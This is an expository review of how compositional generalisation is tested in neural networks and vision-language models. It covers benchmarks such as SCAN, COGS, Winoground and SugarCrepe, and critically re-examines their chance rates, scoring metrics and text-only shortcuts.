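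The test with "turn left" has the same design as the one with "jump" but nearly the opposite result. Lake and Baroni attribute this to the training data, where the action LTURN also appears in the longer outputs for commands like "walk left", while JUMP appears only in the output for "jump". Even when the networks succeed, they do not appear to follow rules. One network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but failed on "jump right and turn left".

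Adding a few longer "jump" commands to the training data gradually improved accuracy on the remaining ones, which was 38.3% after 8 additions and 88.4% after 32. A learner with a rule for "twice" should need only enough evidence to recognise "jump" as a verb like the others. Lake and Baroni concede that a single isolated command may not provide this evidence, although they suspect that it would be enough for people.

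The network's activation vector for "run" was close to its vector for "look" (a cosine of 0.73), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15. This internal evidence agrees with the behaviour. The network apparently never learned to represent "jump" as the same type of thing as "run", so whatever it had learned about "twice" did not carry over to "jump".

### Harder tests in the same style

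*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) brought the design closer to English. Networks translate sentences into logical forms, such as "A cat smiled" into "cat($x_1$) AND smile.agent($x_2$, $x_1$)", which means that there is a cat and it is the agent of a smiling event. The 24,155 training examples leave out 21 kinds of sentence that the networks are then tested on. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training, and the network must interpret it as an object in the test. Another kind has clauses nested three to twelve deep, when training sentences go at most two deep. Recurrent networks and Transformers (the architecture behind most current language models) scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences but only 16–35% on the kinds left out of training. New combinations of grammatical structures were harder than familiar words in new positions.

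Some of this failure came from the output format. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of how COGS writes its logical forms have a large effect on scores. For example, COGS numbers each entity by the position of its word in the sentence. Longer sentences need higher numbers than the network was trained to write, so it could get the numbers wrong even if it correctly identified who did what.

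*ClassicLogic* (2026) describes CFQ (Keysers et al., 2020) as a more realistic test based on querying a large knowledge base. CFQ's training and test questions are built from the same parts, but the combinations of those parts overlap as little as possible.

In *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Hupkes and colleagues replaced the single score with five tests:

- systematicity: recombining known parts;
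- productivity: handling sequences longer than any in training;
- substitutivity: treating synonyms alike;
- localism: building a meaning from its immediate parts;
- overgeneralisation: extending a rule to exceptions.

On their artificial task, systematicity scores were 33% lower than overall accuracy for a recurrent network, 34% lower for a convolutional one and 22% lower for a Transformer. They also trained networks on data that included some longer sequences, to separate the difficulty of long sequences from that of unfamiliar lengths. They warn against using the scores to judge whole architectures, since they did not vary the training settings.

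These results seemed to support Fodor and Pylyshyn, but Lake and Baroni had already suggested that a network might discover general rules if it trained on many small tasks that share them, with the goal of succeeding on new tasks. In 2023 they published a method of this kind, Meta-Learning for Compositionality. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) credits it with showing that networks can reach human-like systematicity when researchers optimise them specifically for compositional skills.

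This is a good reply to the claim that neural networks cannot be systematic, but a weaker reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's own argument, because the trained network might be implementing a symbol system. They also asked why human thought is systematic as a matter of course, and a network that becomes systematic under special training does not explain this unless human learning involves something similar.

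Researchers still use the held-out design with small networks. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue that SCAN and COGS are too easy in one respect, because the input already specifies which parts to combine and in what order. In their task, a Transformer receives two 6 × 6 boards of digits and must find a series of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block, that turns one board into the other. They trained seven models on 30 million examples. The largest solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out test, but only 55.3% of a set that included many moves that partly cancel one another, and 15.8% of the hardest third of that set. The gap remained even when the solutions were no longer than those in training. It mostly disappeared when the researchers limited the interactions between moves or gave the model all but the last move.

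Qi and colleagues conclude that older tests leave out much of what systematic generalisation involves, but that depends on how broadly one defines the term. A solver could correctly represent every move and how moves combine, and still fail to find the right series among an enormous number of possibilities. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence against compositional structure than the failure on "jump twice", which required no search.

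### When nobody knows what was in the training data

All of these studies used networks trained from scratch. When a language model is pretrained on the web, nobody can confirm that a given combination was absent from its training data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem combination leakage. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, make a similar point about SCAN, COGS and Hupkes's task, whose artificial or restricted sentences are probably well represented in pretraining data.

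If supposedly new combinations have leaked into the training data, a model that interprets one correctly may be remembering it, so its success is ambiguous. Leakage doesn't weaken the evidence from failures in the same way, because having seen a combination before wouldn't explain why the model got it wrong.

Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the meanings as well as the combinations. If a researcher makes up a new code and explains it only through examples in the prompt, the model's earlier training data cannot contain the answers. That data may include many similar codes, but general skill at working out codes is close to what the test is supposed to measure. Xu and colleagues propose a rule-writing task that uses invented codes of this kind, though the main advantage they give is that the task has no held-out set that could leak.

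### Asking a model to write the rule

The input is a string of four letters, with two possible letters at each position, which gives 16 strings. The output is a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars, and each letter determines four cells. In the "rows" version, for example, the first letter determines the first row, the second letter the second row, and so on. The model sees all 16 strings with their grids and has to write a Python program that describes the rules.

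A program can do this in very different ways. It can store eight rules, one for each letter, or it can list all 16 grids, like the table of a hundred coloured shapes described earlier. The score rewards the first kind of program. Suppose the program contains mappings numbered $z$, each linking $n_z$ letters to $m_z$ cells, and gets $E$ of the 16 grids wrong. Its size, with a penalty for errors, is

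$$L = \sum_z (n_z + m_z) + 20E,$$

and its score, kept between 0 and 100, is

$$C = 100 \cdot \frac{320 - L}{280}.$$

Eight correct rules that each link one letter to four cells give $L = 8 \times 5 = 40$ and a score of 100. A full list gives $L = 16 \times 20 = 320$ and a score of 0. Each wrong grid lowers the score by about seven points.

Xu and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 30 randomly generated codes for each version of the task. These are the average scores for four of them:

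| Model | Rows | 2 × 2 blocks | Columns | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every version has the same logical structure, so a learner that compared strings differing in one letter would find them equally easy. The models did much better when each letter controlled a continuous stretch of text. Even shuffling which letter controlled which row reduced DeepSeek-R1's score from 89.8 to 26.5, although Claude 3.7's fell by only about six points.

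The same low score can have different causes. GPT-4o wrote short programs that got nearly every grid wrong in the rows version, while Gemini 2.5 wrote long programs that got every grid right in the columns version. Listing the examples is a safe way to reproduce them, so Gemini may have listed them even if it could have found the rule.

Lack of programming skill is an unlikely explanation. When Xu and colleagues gave four models the rules for the random version in plain English, the models turned them into programs with 98–100% accuracy.

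The most interesting comparison is with an ordinary held-out test on the same codes, in which each model saw eight examples and had to produce the grid for a new string. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 (a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers) got 86.7% of the new grids right in the blocks version, but its rule-writing score was 1.9. Each grid has 16 cells with two possible values, so blind guessing would succeed about once in 65,536 attempts. The model evidently generalised to new combinations in a code it could not have memorised, but it did not write down a compact rule.

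Xu and colleagues leave open which measure is better, because writing rules and producing answers may be different processes. The held-out result seems more relevant to whether the model combines parts, because describing a rule is a further ability. Many people who speak grammatically can't state the rules of grammar. It is also risky to assume that a model that writes a perfect program uses that rule when it answers directly.

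More recent models can write rules for much richer material. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), models write explicit logical theories for answering questions about scenes. Three of the four frontier models scored 100% on CLEVR, which uses pictures of simple coloured shapes, and 92.7–95.3% on CLEVRER, which uses videos of moving objects. GPT-5 scored only 41.8% on GQA, which uses photographs, mostly because its theory gave no answer to many questions. The paper treats this as a gap in coverage, not in reasoning. However, CLEVR dates from 2017, so a model could have read about its rules during training, just as it could have seen supposedly new combinations.

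### Stating a concept and applying it

Another kind of test checks whether a model uses a concept consistently, without new combinations. An example is whether "slant rhyme" is the same concept when a model defines it and when it looks for slant rhymes in a poem. This is a rough behavioural counterpart of `is_token_of_type`, which tested whether "horizontal" is the same symbol in different pictures.

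Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by explaining why exams work for people. Nobody can check every possible use of a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

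They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that classifies every relevant string as a valid use or not. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ that no person could answer correctly without having the right interpretation $f^*$. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages, if

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*.$$

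For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce one, and then recognised that its own lines did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as an initial test of understanding. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The researchers then measured how often a model that had defined a concept correctly failed to apply it. The failure rate was 0.40 for generating examples, 0.40 for editing them and 0.55 for classifying them. The classification figure is doubled so that 1 corresponds to guessing, and the models actually misclassified about 28% of the examples.

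Calling these failures non-human assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it. This seems too strong, since many people could explain what a Shakespearean sonnet is and then write one with faulty metre. The study has no human comparison group, though it gives examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to make. The researchers also tried stricter keystones, in which a model had to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, but performance on further questions improved only modestly.

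A second measure, incoherence, compares a model's answers with each other instead of with people's. The model produces an example or a non-example of a concept, then judges it in a separate query. Incoherence is the rate at which the two disagree, again doubled so that 1 means chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 had a failure rate of 0.52 on editing, tied for the worst of the seven models. Its uses of a concept can be consistent but wrong, which looks more like an ordinary misunderstanding, or difficulty with the task, than like two conflicting versions of the concept.

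o3-mini did not do so well on a broader version of the self-check. After answering a benchmark question correctly, each model wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. The average failure rate was 0.62 on the doubled scale, and o3-mini's was 0.66.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but there is some evidence that newer ones still have the problem. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five trials each of a multi-stage task, and they passed 6 of the 15. Claude passed three of its five. In the other two, it stated the rules correctly at the first stage, then dropped or distorted one when it rewrote them in a form it could apply. GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly failed at other stages. Five trials per model are too few to rank the models or estimate how common the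 problem is, but they show that a newer model can still state rules correctly and then fail to apply them correctly.

### Adjectives and nouns: outputs against probes

Dhar and colleagues ran behavioural tests and feature identification on the same models and material, which few studies of compositionality do. They used adjective-noun phrases and tested whether models draw the right inferences from them.

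- AddOne asks whether a sentence still follows when the adjective is dropped. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record. "The alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that a thief was arrested.
- PLANE asks whether an adjective carries over to a more general noun. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- CompComb has 45 sets of words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". The model has to say which of the last two is closer in meaning to the first.

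Dhar and colleagues match these tasks to three of Hupkes's tests: substitutivity, systematicity and overgeneralisation. The match is loose, since "new record" is not really a synonym of "record". The tasks replace the held-out design but don't solve its leakage problem, because they don't guarantee that any phrase is new to the model.

The study covers four model families, each with a basic version, a version trained to follow instructions and a larger version. The AddOne and PLANE scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible answer, weighted by how often that answer is the right one. CompComb uses accuracy.

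| Model | AddOne | PLANE | CompComb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 77.97 | 36.70 | 66.67 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, instructions | 18.01 | 33.73 | 72.59 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 78.49 | 35.35 | 45.93 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 95.56 |
| CodeLlama 7B, instructions | 75.36 | 42.67 | 71.11 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 54.92 | 33.33 | 93.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.58 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, instructions | 20.87 | 34.57 | 73.34 |
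| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.62 | 38.14 | 71.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instructions | 29.61 | 33.33 | 73.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.76 | 36.84 | 45.19 |

The scores vary widely between versions of the same model, and neither size nor instruction training reliably improves them. Results from the models' internal representations vary much less. For AddOne and PLANE, Dhar and colleagues trained a linear probe on every fifth layer to predict the right answer. For CompComb, they checked whether the vector for "coat" was closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat". The results were consistently above a random baseline for all the models, and on AddOne and PLANE they were typically best in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably develop compositional representations but often fail to use them in their answers.

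The repeated scores in the table suggest a simpler explanation. Suppose a model gives the same answer to every question, and that answer is correct for a share $p$ of them. Its precision for that answer is $p$ and its recall is 1, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. Its F1 for the other answer is zero. The weighted F1 is therefore

$$p \cdot \frac{2p}{1+p} = \frac{2p^2}{1+p}.$$

A model that always gives the same answer has a weighted F1 of exactly 33.33% if the two answers are equally common, and five models have this score on PLANE. If that answer is correct for 330 of the 387 questions in AddOne's validation set, the weighted F1 is 78.49%, the score of three models on AddOne. The paper does not state how common each answer is, so the matching scores don't prove that these models always give the same answer, but identical scores from unrelated models are hard to explain in any other way.

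The remaining scores are hardly better. No model scores above 78.49 on AddOne. On PLANE, the best model scored 42.67, while random guessing would score about 50 if the answers are balanced. Even the large changes in AddOne scores could occur without the model using the sentences. With the same 330 to 387 split, a model that ignored the question and picked the common answer at random 10% of the time would score about 19, close to the 18.01 scored by the instruction-trained LLaMA-2. Instruction training may have changed which answer the model tends to give without affecting what it has learned about adjectives.

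The AddOne and PLANE outputs therefore provide almost no evidence for or against compositional structure. If a model always answers "yes", the prompt has failed to draw on the relevant concepts, but the model may still have them. On CompComb, by contrast, CodeLlama 7B scored 95.56%, where guessing would score 50%. But a model can know that a trenchcoat is a coat and a turncoat is a traitor by storing the meaning of each whole word, without a rule for combining the parts.

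The probe results need a better baseline too. If AddOne's answers are as unbalanced as the scores suggest, random guessing scores about 57, while always giving the common answer scores 78.49. A probe could learn from its training labels to always give the common answer, and so look well above chance. For PLANE, a probe might succeed by recognising the adjective. If "red" usually carries over to the general noun and "small" usually doesn't, the probe only needs to identify that word from the activation. Testing the probe on adjectives missing from its training data would help to rule this out, as Lovering and Pavlick tested theirs on unseen classes.

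Even a probe that passed this check would show only that the information is present, and Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that the models use it. They also compare a probe that learned from thousands of labelled examples with a model that had to answer from a prompt. A fairer comparison would give the outputs some of the same help. One of their two scoring methods compares the probabilities of the two answers:

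$$s(x) = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x).$$

The model counts as answering "yes" whenever $s(x)$ is above zero. If it has a strong general bias towards "yes", $s(x)$ may be positive for every question and still be higher when "yes" is correct. Choosing a better cut-off from labelled examples would reveal this difference. A probe makes the same adjustment when it learns its constant $c$. If the outputs still carried no information about the correct answer while a properly controlled probe succeeded, there would be a real mismatch between behaviour and representation.

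That experiment would also need newer models. The models in this study have 2 to 14 billion parameters and come from families released in 2023 and 2024. Half of them specialise in computer code. The models' trouble with "small elephant" is poor evidence about what current frontier models can do.

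## Image-caption matching tests

Some vision-language models, such as CLIP, turn an image into one vector and a caption into another, and output a score for how similar the two are instead of a written answer. To test whether such a model can bind, researchers give it images and captions that differ only in how the parts are arranged, and check which pairs score highest. Most of these tests change only the input and don't hold any combinations out of training. They can therefore show that a model distinguishes "a red cube beside a blue sphere" from the swapped arrangement, but not that it has a rule for arrangements it has never encountered.

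### Two images, two captions and four scores

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known test of this kind. Each of its 400 examples has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model that ignores word order cannot pass because it gives both captions the same score.

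Let $s_{ij}$ be the model's score for image $i$ with caption $j$, where image 1 belongs with caption 1 and image 2 with caption 2. An example can pass or fail on three measures:

- The text score requires the right caption for each image: $s_{11} > s_{12}$ and $s_{22} > s_{21}$.
- The image score requires the right image for each caption: $s_{11} > s_{21}$ and $s_{22} > s_{12}$.
- The group score requires all four of these inequalities.

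Suppose that a model gives these scores:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Image 2 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

For each image, the model scores the right caption higher, so the example passes on the text score. But caption 1 scores higher with image 2 (0.33) than with image 1 (0.31), so the example fails on the image score and therefore on the group score. The correct pairing still has a higher total (0.31 + 0.34 = 0.65) than the swapped pairing (0.29 + 0.33 = 0.62).

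These are the percentages of examples that people and some of the 2022 models passed:

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Random scores | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| FLAVA, matching version | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |
| UNITER, large | 38.00 | 14.00 | 10.50 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| VisualBERT | 15.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |

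None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested beat chance on the image or group score. CLIP's text score was 22.75% on the 233 examples that swap relation words, such as verbs and prepositions, but 80.77% on 26 examples where the swap often changes the words themselves, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". CLIP may tell those captions apart by their words without using word order.

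Some of Winoground's difficulty has little to do with arrangement. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an earlier analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. Failing one of these examples is weaker evidence that a model cannot bind.

### Chance rates and the better pairing

The chance rates assume that a model assigns four independent random scores. It then has a 1/2 chance of choosing the right caption for each image, so it passes the text score 1/4 of the time, and likewise the image score. The group score requires both correct scores to exceed both wrong ones. In other words, the two highest of the four scores must be $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$. Any two of the four are equally likely to be the highest, so

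$$P(\text{group}) = \frac{1}{\binom{4}{2}} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, prove that a random scorer passes a test with $k$ images and $k$ captions with probability $(k-1)!/(2k-1)!$. With three of each, the probability is 1 in 60.

They argue that the group score makes models look worse than they are, because it can fail a model whose scores favour the correct pairing overall. Their alternative measure, GroupMatch, compares the totals. An example passes if

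$$s_{11} + s_{22} > s_{12} + s_{21}.$$

There are only two possible pairings, and random scores are equally likely to favour either, so the chance rate is 1/2. Changing the measure has a large effect on Winoground results:

| Model | Group score | GroupMatch | GroupMatch after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | 60.00 | 65.44 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | 67.00 | 72.50 |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00 | 69.50 | 72.75 |
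| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 | not tested |

SigLIP is a model of the same general type as CLIP. GPT-4.1 is a language model that also accepts images.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a model can turn a GroupMatch pass into a group-score pass by choosing the pairing with the higher total and training on it until it is memorised. As they also note, this would raise a random scorer from 1/6 to 1/2, so the procedure can triple a score without any knowledge of the pictures. To allow for guessing, suppose a model reliably matches a share $q$ of the examples and picks at random on the rest. It then passes GroupMatch on a share $q + (1-q)/2$. Under this simple assumption, SigLIP-B16's 67% corresponds to reliably matching about 34% of the examples, CLIP-B16's 60% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's 91.38% to 83%. After this correction, CLIP and SigLIP still do better than their group scores suggested, but by much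 less than with the raw GroupMatch scores.

The paper also describes GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first result above the human score of 85.5%, but the first figure is a GroupMatch score and the second is a group score. Anyone who passes the group score on an example also passes GroupMatch, so people would score at least 85.5% on GroupMatch and perhaps much more. The crowd workers saw only one image and one caption at a time and had to say whether they matched. Thrush and colleagues expected that people might do substantially better if shown both images and both captions together.

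The self-training step uses GroupMatch to improve a model on the test examples without giving it the answers:

1. For each example, choose the pairing with the higher total and note how far ahead it is.
2. Keep the examples with the largest margins, at first about 15–30% of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on those pairings as though they were correct.
4. Lower the required margin and repeat, until the training set includes more than 90% of the examples.

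Self-training added 3 to 6 points for the CLIP and SigLIP models on Winoground. On WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations with one image and four captions, it raised scores by as much as 85.7% relative to the starting score. GroupMatch and the ordinary score are identical on WhatsUp, so self-training has a benefit separate from the change of measure. However, the final scores are weaker evidence about what the original model represented, because they come from a model that has already trained on the test images and captions.

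### Bias towards an image, and wrong captions

Trained models scored below chance because their four scores are not independent. A model may tend to score one image higher regardless of the caption, perhaps because the objects are easier to see in it. If this bias is larger than the effect of word order, that image gets the higher score for both captions and the model fails the group score.

Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, measure how often this happens. They split the scores for image $i$ into an average and a difference:

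$$a_i = \frac{s_{i1} + s_{i2}}{2}, \qquad b_i = \frac{s_{i1} - s_{i2}}{2}.$$

An example passes on the image score exactly when

$$b_1 - b_2 > |a_1 - a_2|.$$

In the worked example, $b_1 - b_2$ is 0.015, while the averages of 0.30 and 0.335 differ by 0.035. GroupMatch only requires $b_1 - b_2$ to be positive. In 213 (60%) of CLIP's 355 image-score failures on Winoground, as in this example, the correct pairing had the higher total but the difference between the images was too large. For the other four CLIP and SigLIP models in the study, the share was 61–64%.

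Anudeep and Poddar remove the difference by changing the internal state. For each example, they average the two caption vectors $C_1$ and $C_2$ and ablate that direction from both image vectors. Caption vectors have length one, so

$$(C_1 + C_2)\cdot(C_1 - C_2) = \|C_1\|^2 - \|C_2\|^2 = 0.$$

The average is therefore at right angles to the difference between the captions, so ablating it cannot change which caption scores higher for either image. The ablation also sets $a_1$ and $a_2$ to zero, so every example that passed on the text score now passes on the group score too.

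CLIP's group score rose from 9% to 31%, the same as its text score. As a control, ablating the average of an unrelated pair of captions lowered the group score to 7%. So CLIP had failed on 22% of examples only because the group score compares scores across images. In the 69% of examples that still failed, CLIP had chosen the wrong caption for at least one image.

These results also help to weigh the objection that GroupMatch makes the task easier by using the fact that each image has exactly one caption. Suppose captions 1 and 2 score 0.40 and 0.30 for image 1, and 0.33 and 0.31 for image 2. The model chooses caption 1 for both images, which is wrong for image 2. But its preference is stronger for image 1, so the pairing with the higher total assigns caption 1 to image 1 and leaves caption 2 for image 2. GroupMatch counts this as a success because that pairing, which totals 0.71 against 0.63,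 is correct.

CLIP gave the correct pairing the higher total in 64.5% of examples but chose the right caption for both images in only 31%. In the 33.5% of examples that make up the difference, more than half of its GroupMatch successes, the correct match depended on elimination. GroupMatch therefore overstates how well CLIP would choose a caption for a single photograph, where there is no second photograph to use for elimination.

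An advantage of GroupMatch is that it is unaffected by biases unrelated to arrangement. If a model adds a constant to every score for one image, or to every score for one caption, both totals change by the same amount. By contrast, a model that slightly favours one caption with every image will often fail on the text score. The adjective tests had the same problem, since a constant bias towards "yes" could hide a real difference between questions. A GroupMatch score well above 50% is therefore good evidence that a model's vectors carry some information about which arrangement is which. The text score is better for predicting whether the model will choose the right caption.

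Zhu and colleagues also dropped the groups of two, pooling all the Winoground images and captions and looking for the best one-to-one assignment. SigLIP-B16 got 44.38% right. The objection still applies, since this version also assumes one caption per image. The task is also rather different, because much of it involves telling unrelated subjects apart.

### Passing without the picture

Other tests use one image with a right and a wrong caption, so a model can succeed for the wrong reason. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) introduced ARO, a benchmark of attributes, relations and word order, in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. They reported that leading models often linked properties to the wrong objects and were very insensitive to word order. They suggested that contrastive training, which rewards a model for matching images with their own captions,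 rarely requires it to learn how their parts are arranged.

But many of ARO's wrong captions are absurd, such as "The grass is eating the horse", and can be rejected without seeing the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two models that had no access to the images, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar. They beat 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 tasks from existing benchmarks.

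This does not show that CLIP used the same shortcut. Like leaked training data, a shortcut could explain a model's successes but not its failures, so ARO's evidence of poor binding holds up better than later claims to have fixed it. NegCLIP, one proposed fix, trains CLIP to reject wrong captions made by swapping or replacing words. Hsieh and colleagues compared a version trained on swaps with an ordinarily fine-tuned model. On swapped captions made by the older rules, NegCLIP scored 94.48% and the ordinary model 68.81%. On more natural swapped captions, they scored 76.21% and 70.83%, while people scored 99.50%. NegCLIP had apparently learned to recognise the artificial captions more than to understand arrangement.

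The natural captions come from SugarCrepe, which Hsieh and colleagues built to remove the shortcut. ChatGPT wrote wrong captions by replacing, swapping or adding parts, and people removed any that were true of the picture. The researchers then measured how much more plausible and grammatical each right caption was than its wrong one. They discarded examples until, for each size of gap, the right caption scored higher as often as the wrong one, which left 7,512. The accuracy of the plausibility and grammar models fell to 49–50%. CLIP models scored 51–67% on swapped objects and 50–75% on swapped attributes.

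SugarCrepe's filter worked only against the models used to build it. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* and showed that other text-only models could still solve SugarCrepe. The best of these, a captioning model given no image during the test, averaged 82.4%, compared with 72.9% for CLIP. The study used several controls to tell the shortcuts apart.

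Length is the clearest case. A language model gives a caption the log-probability

$$\log P(C) = \sum_i \log P(c_i \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1}).$$

Each extra word adds a negative term to a caption's total log-probability, so the total tends to favour shorter captions. SugarCrepe makes some wrong captions by adding an object, which makes them longer. The language model LLaMA 2 chose the right caption in 92.0% of these examples when the researchers compared totals, but in only 16.3% when they divided the totals by length. Anudeep and Poddar use a simpler control that always chooses the shorter caption.

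| Shortcut | Control that exposes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd or ungrammatical wrong captions | Rate captions for plausibility and grammar without the image | Better than 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 older tasks |
| Longer wrong captions | Always choose the shorter caption | 98.8–99.1% on SugarCrepe's added objects and attributes |
| Wording typical of the source dataset | Fine-tune a text-only model on that dataset's captions and compare | Average on SugarCrepe rises from 79.0% to 82.4% |
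| Wrong captions filtered with one text-only model | Try other text-only models | 52.7% for the model used as a filter, 79.5% for another |

The best text-only model scored 78.4% on swapped attributes and 74.4% on swapped objects, compared with 64.0% and 61.4% for CLIP. Length does not explain this success, because the two captions in a swap are nearly always equally long. SugarCrepe's examples suggest that the wrong captions are less plausible. For a picture of a man swinging a tennis racket while a group watches, the wrong caption has the group swinging the racket while the man watches. That is possible but much less likely, so a language model can guess correctly. Filtering with a single grammar or plausibility model will miss many differences of this kind.

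Winoground's design prevents the text-only shortcut. A scorer that ignores the images gives each caption the same score with both images, so it chooses the same caption twice and is wrong once. It also gets no credit under GroupMatch, because its totals for the two possible pairings are equal. Udandarao and colleagues recommend grouped tests for this reason. They also recommend using more wrong captions per image and taking right and wrong captions from the same source. The two-by-two design is worth keeping because it prevents this kind of false success, but because of image bias, researchers should report the text score and GroupMatch alongside the group score.

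### Recognising the parts or combining them

A model could fail on a long caption because it can't combine the parts or because it can't recognise them. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, try to separate these causes with a test called COMPASS. It uses 5,000 photographs with labelled objects, attributes and relations. A language model writes captions with up to 12 of these parts. For example, "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room. There is a ceiling." has five parts, made up of three objects, one attribute and one relation.

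For each part, the researchers write a wrong caption that changes only that part, for example by replacing "sofa" with "chair". In the composed test, the model must score the right caption above all five wrong ones. In the decomposed test, the model makes five separate choices, such as between "There is a sofa in the image" and "There is a chair in the image", and must get them all right. The integration gap is the pass rate on the decomposed test minus the pass rate on the composed test.

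On captions with all three types of part, the gap was between 0.8 and 5.3 points for six of the seven models. It was sometimes larger on captions with only two types, reaching 17.6 points for OpenCLIP on objects and relations. The seventh model, CE-CLIP, which was trained on deliberately difficult wrong captions, had negative gaps throughout, as low as −20.3. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that having to combine parts does lower performance but explains only some of the failures, and that training like CE-CLIP's can improve joint reasoning.

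These gaps are hard to interpret because the two tests have different chance rates. With five parts, a random scorer passes the composed test 1/6 of the time but the decomposed test only $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$ of the time. Its gap is about −13.5 points, even though it does not combine anything. A gap of zero therefore does not mean that combining the parts adds no difficulty, and CE-CLIP's negative gaps need not mean that it is good at combining them.

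COMPASS is also a weak test of binding. The researchers choose replacements that appear nowhere in the image's labels. If nothing in a scene is labelled white, for example, a model could reject the caption "a white sofa" just by listing the concepts present. A model would need binding if the wrong colour belonged to another object in the image.

The second part of COMPASS, skill load, measures which kinds of detail make captions harder. Here the wrong captions change only objects, only attributes or only relations, and each right caption competes with four of them. For each type of change $t$, the researchers fit

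$$\text{accuracy}_t = \alpha + \beta_O n_O + \beta_A n_A + \beta_R n_R,$$

where $n_O$, $n_A$ and $n_R$ count the objects, attributes and relations in the caption. Each extra attribute lowered accuracy on wrong attributes by 2.4 to 4.1 points across the seven models. Extra objects similarly made wrong objects harder to detect, and extra relations usually did the same for wrong relations.

Errors in one type of part were often easier to detect when the caption had more parts of another type. On captions with objects, attributes and relations, each extra relation raised OpenCLIP's accuracy on wrong objects by 2.3 points. If longer captions only diluted the effect of each word, extra parts of any type should have lowered accuracy. But on captions with only objects and attributes, extra attributes made wrong objects harder to detect for five of the seven models. Gandhi and colleagues suggest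 that models may have limited room to represent several parts of the same type. Testing this would require examining the models' activations.

### Models that read images and text together

CLIP and SigLIP compress a whole image into one vector before comparing it with a caption, which can easily lose information about which colour goes with which shape. LLaVA-1.5-7B instead gives a language model a separate vector for each patch of the image. Anudeep and Poddar measured its Winoground text score at 46.75% and its group score at 30.0%. The CLIP encoder that produces its patch vectors has a text score of only 28.25% when a single image vector is compared with the caption. The patch vectors may contain information that the single vector loses, but LLaVA's language model may also process captions better.

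Anudeep and Poddar also trained a probe on CLIP's single vectors to tell matching from mismatched captions in SugarCrepe. It scored 50.0–51.5% on swaps and replaced attributes, and they conclude that the probe offers no way to improve CLIP's choice of captions. But the probe missed information that the vectors contain. In tests by Hsieh and colleagues, the same version of CLIP chose the right caption for about 80% of replaced attributes and 61–64% of swaps by comparing the same kind of vectors. The probe's task was harder because it had to judge each caption alone, and it had at most a few thousand training examples.

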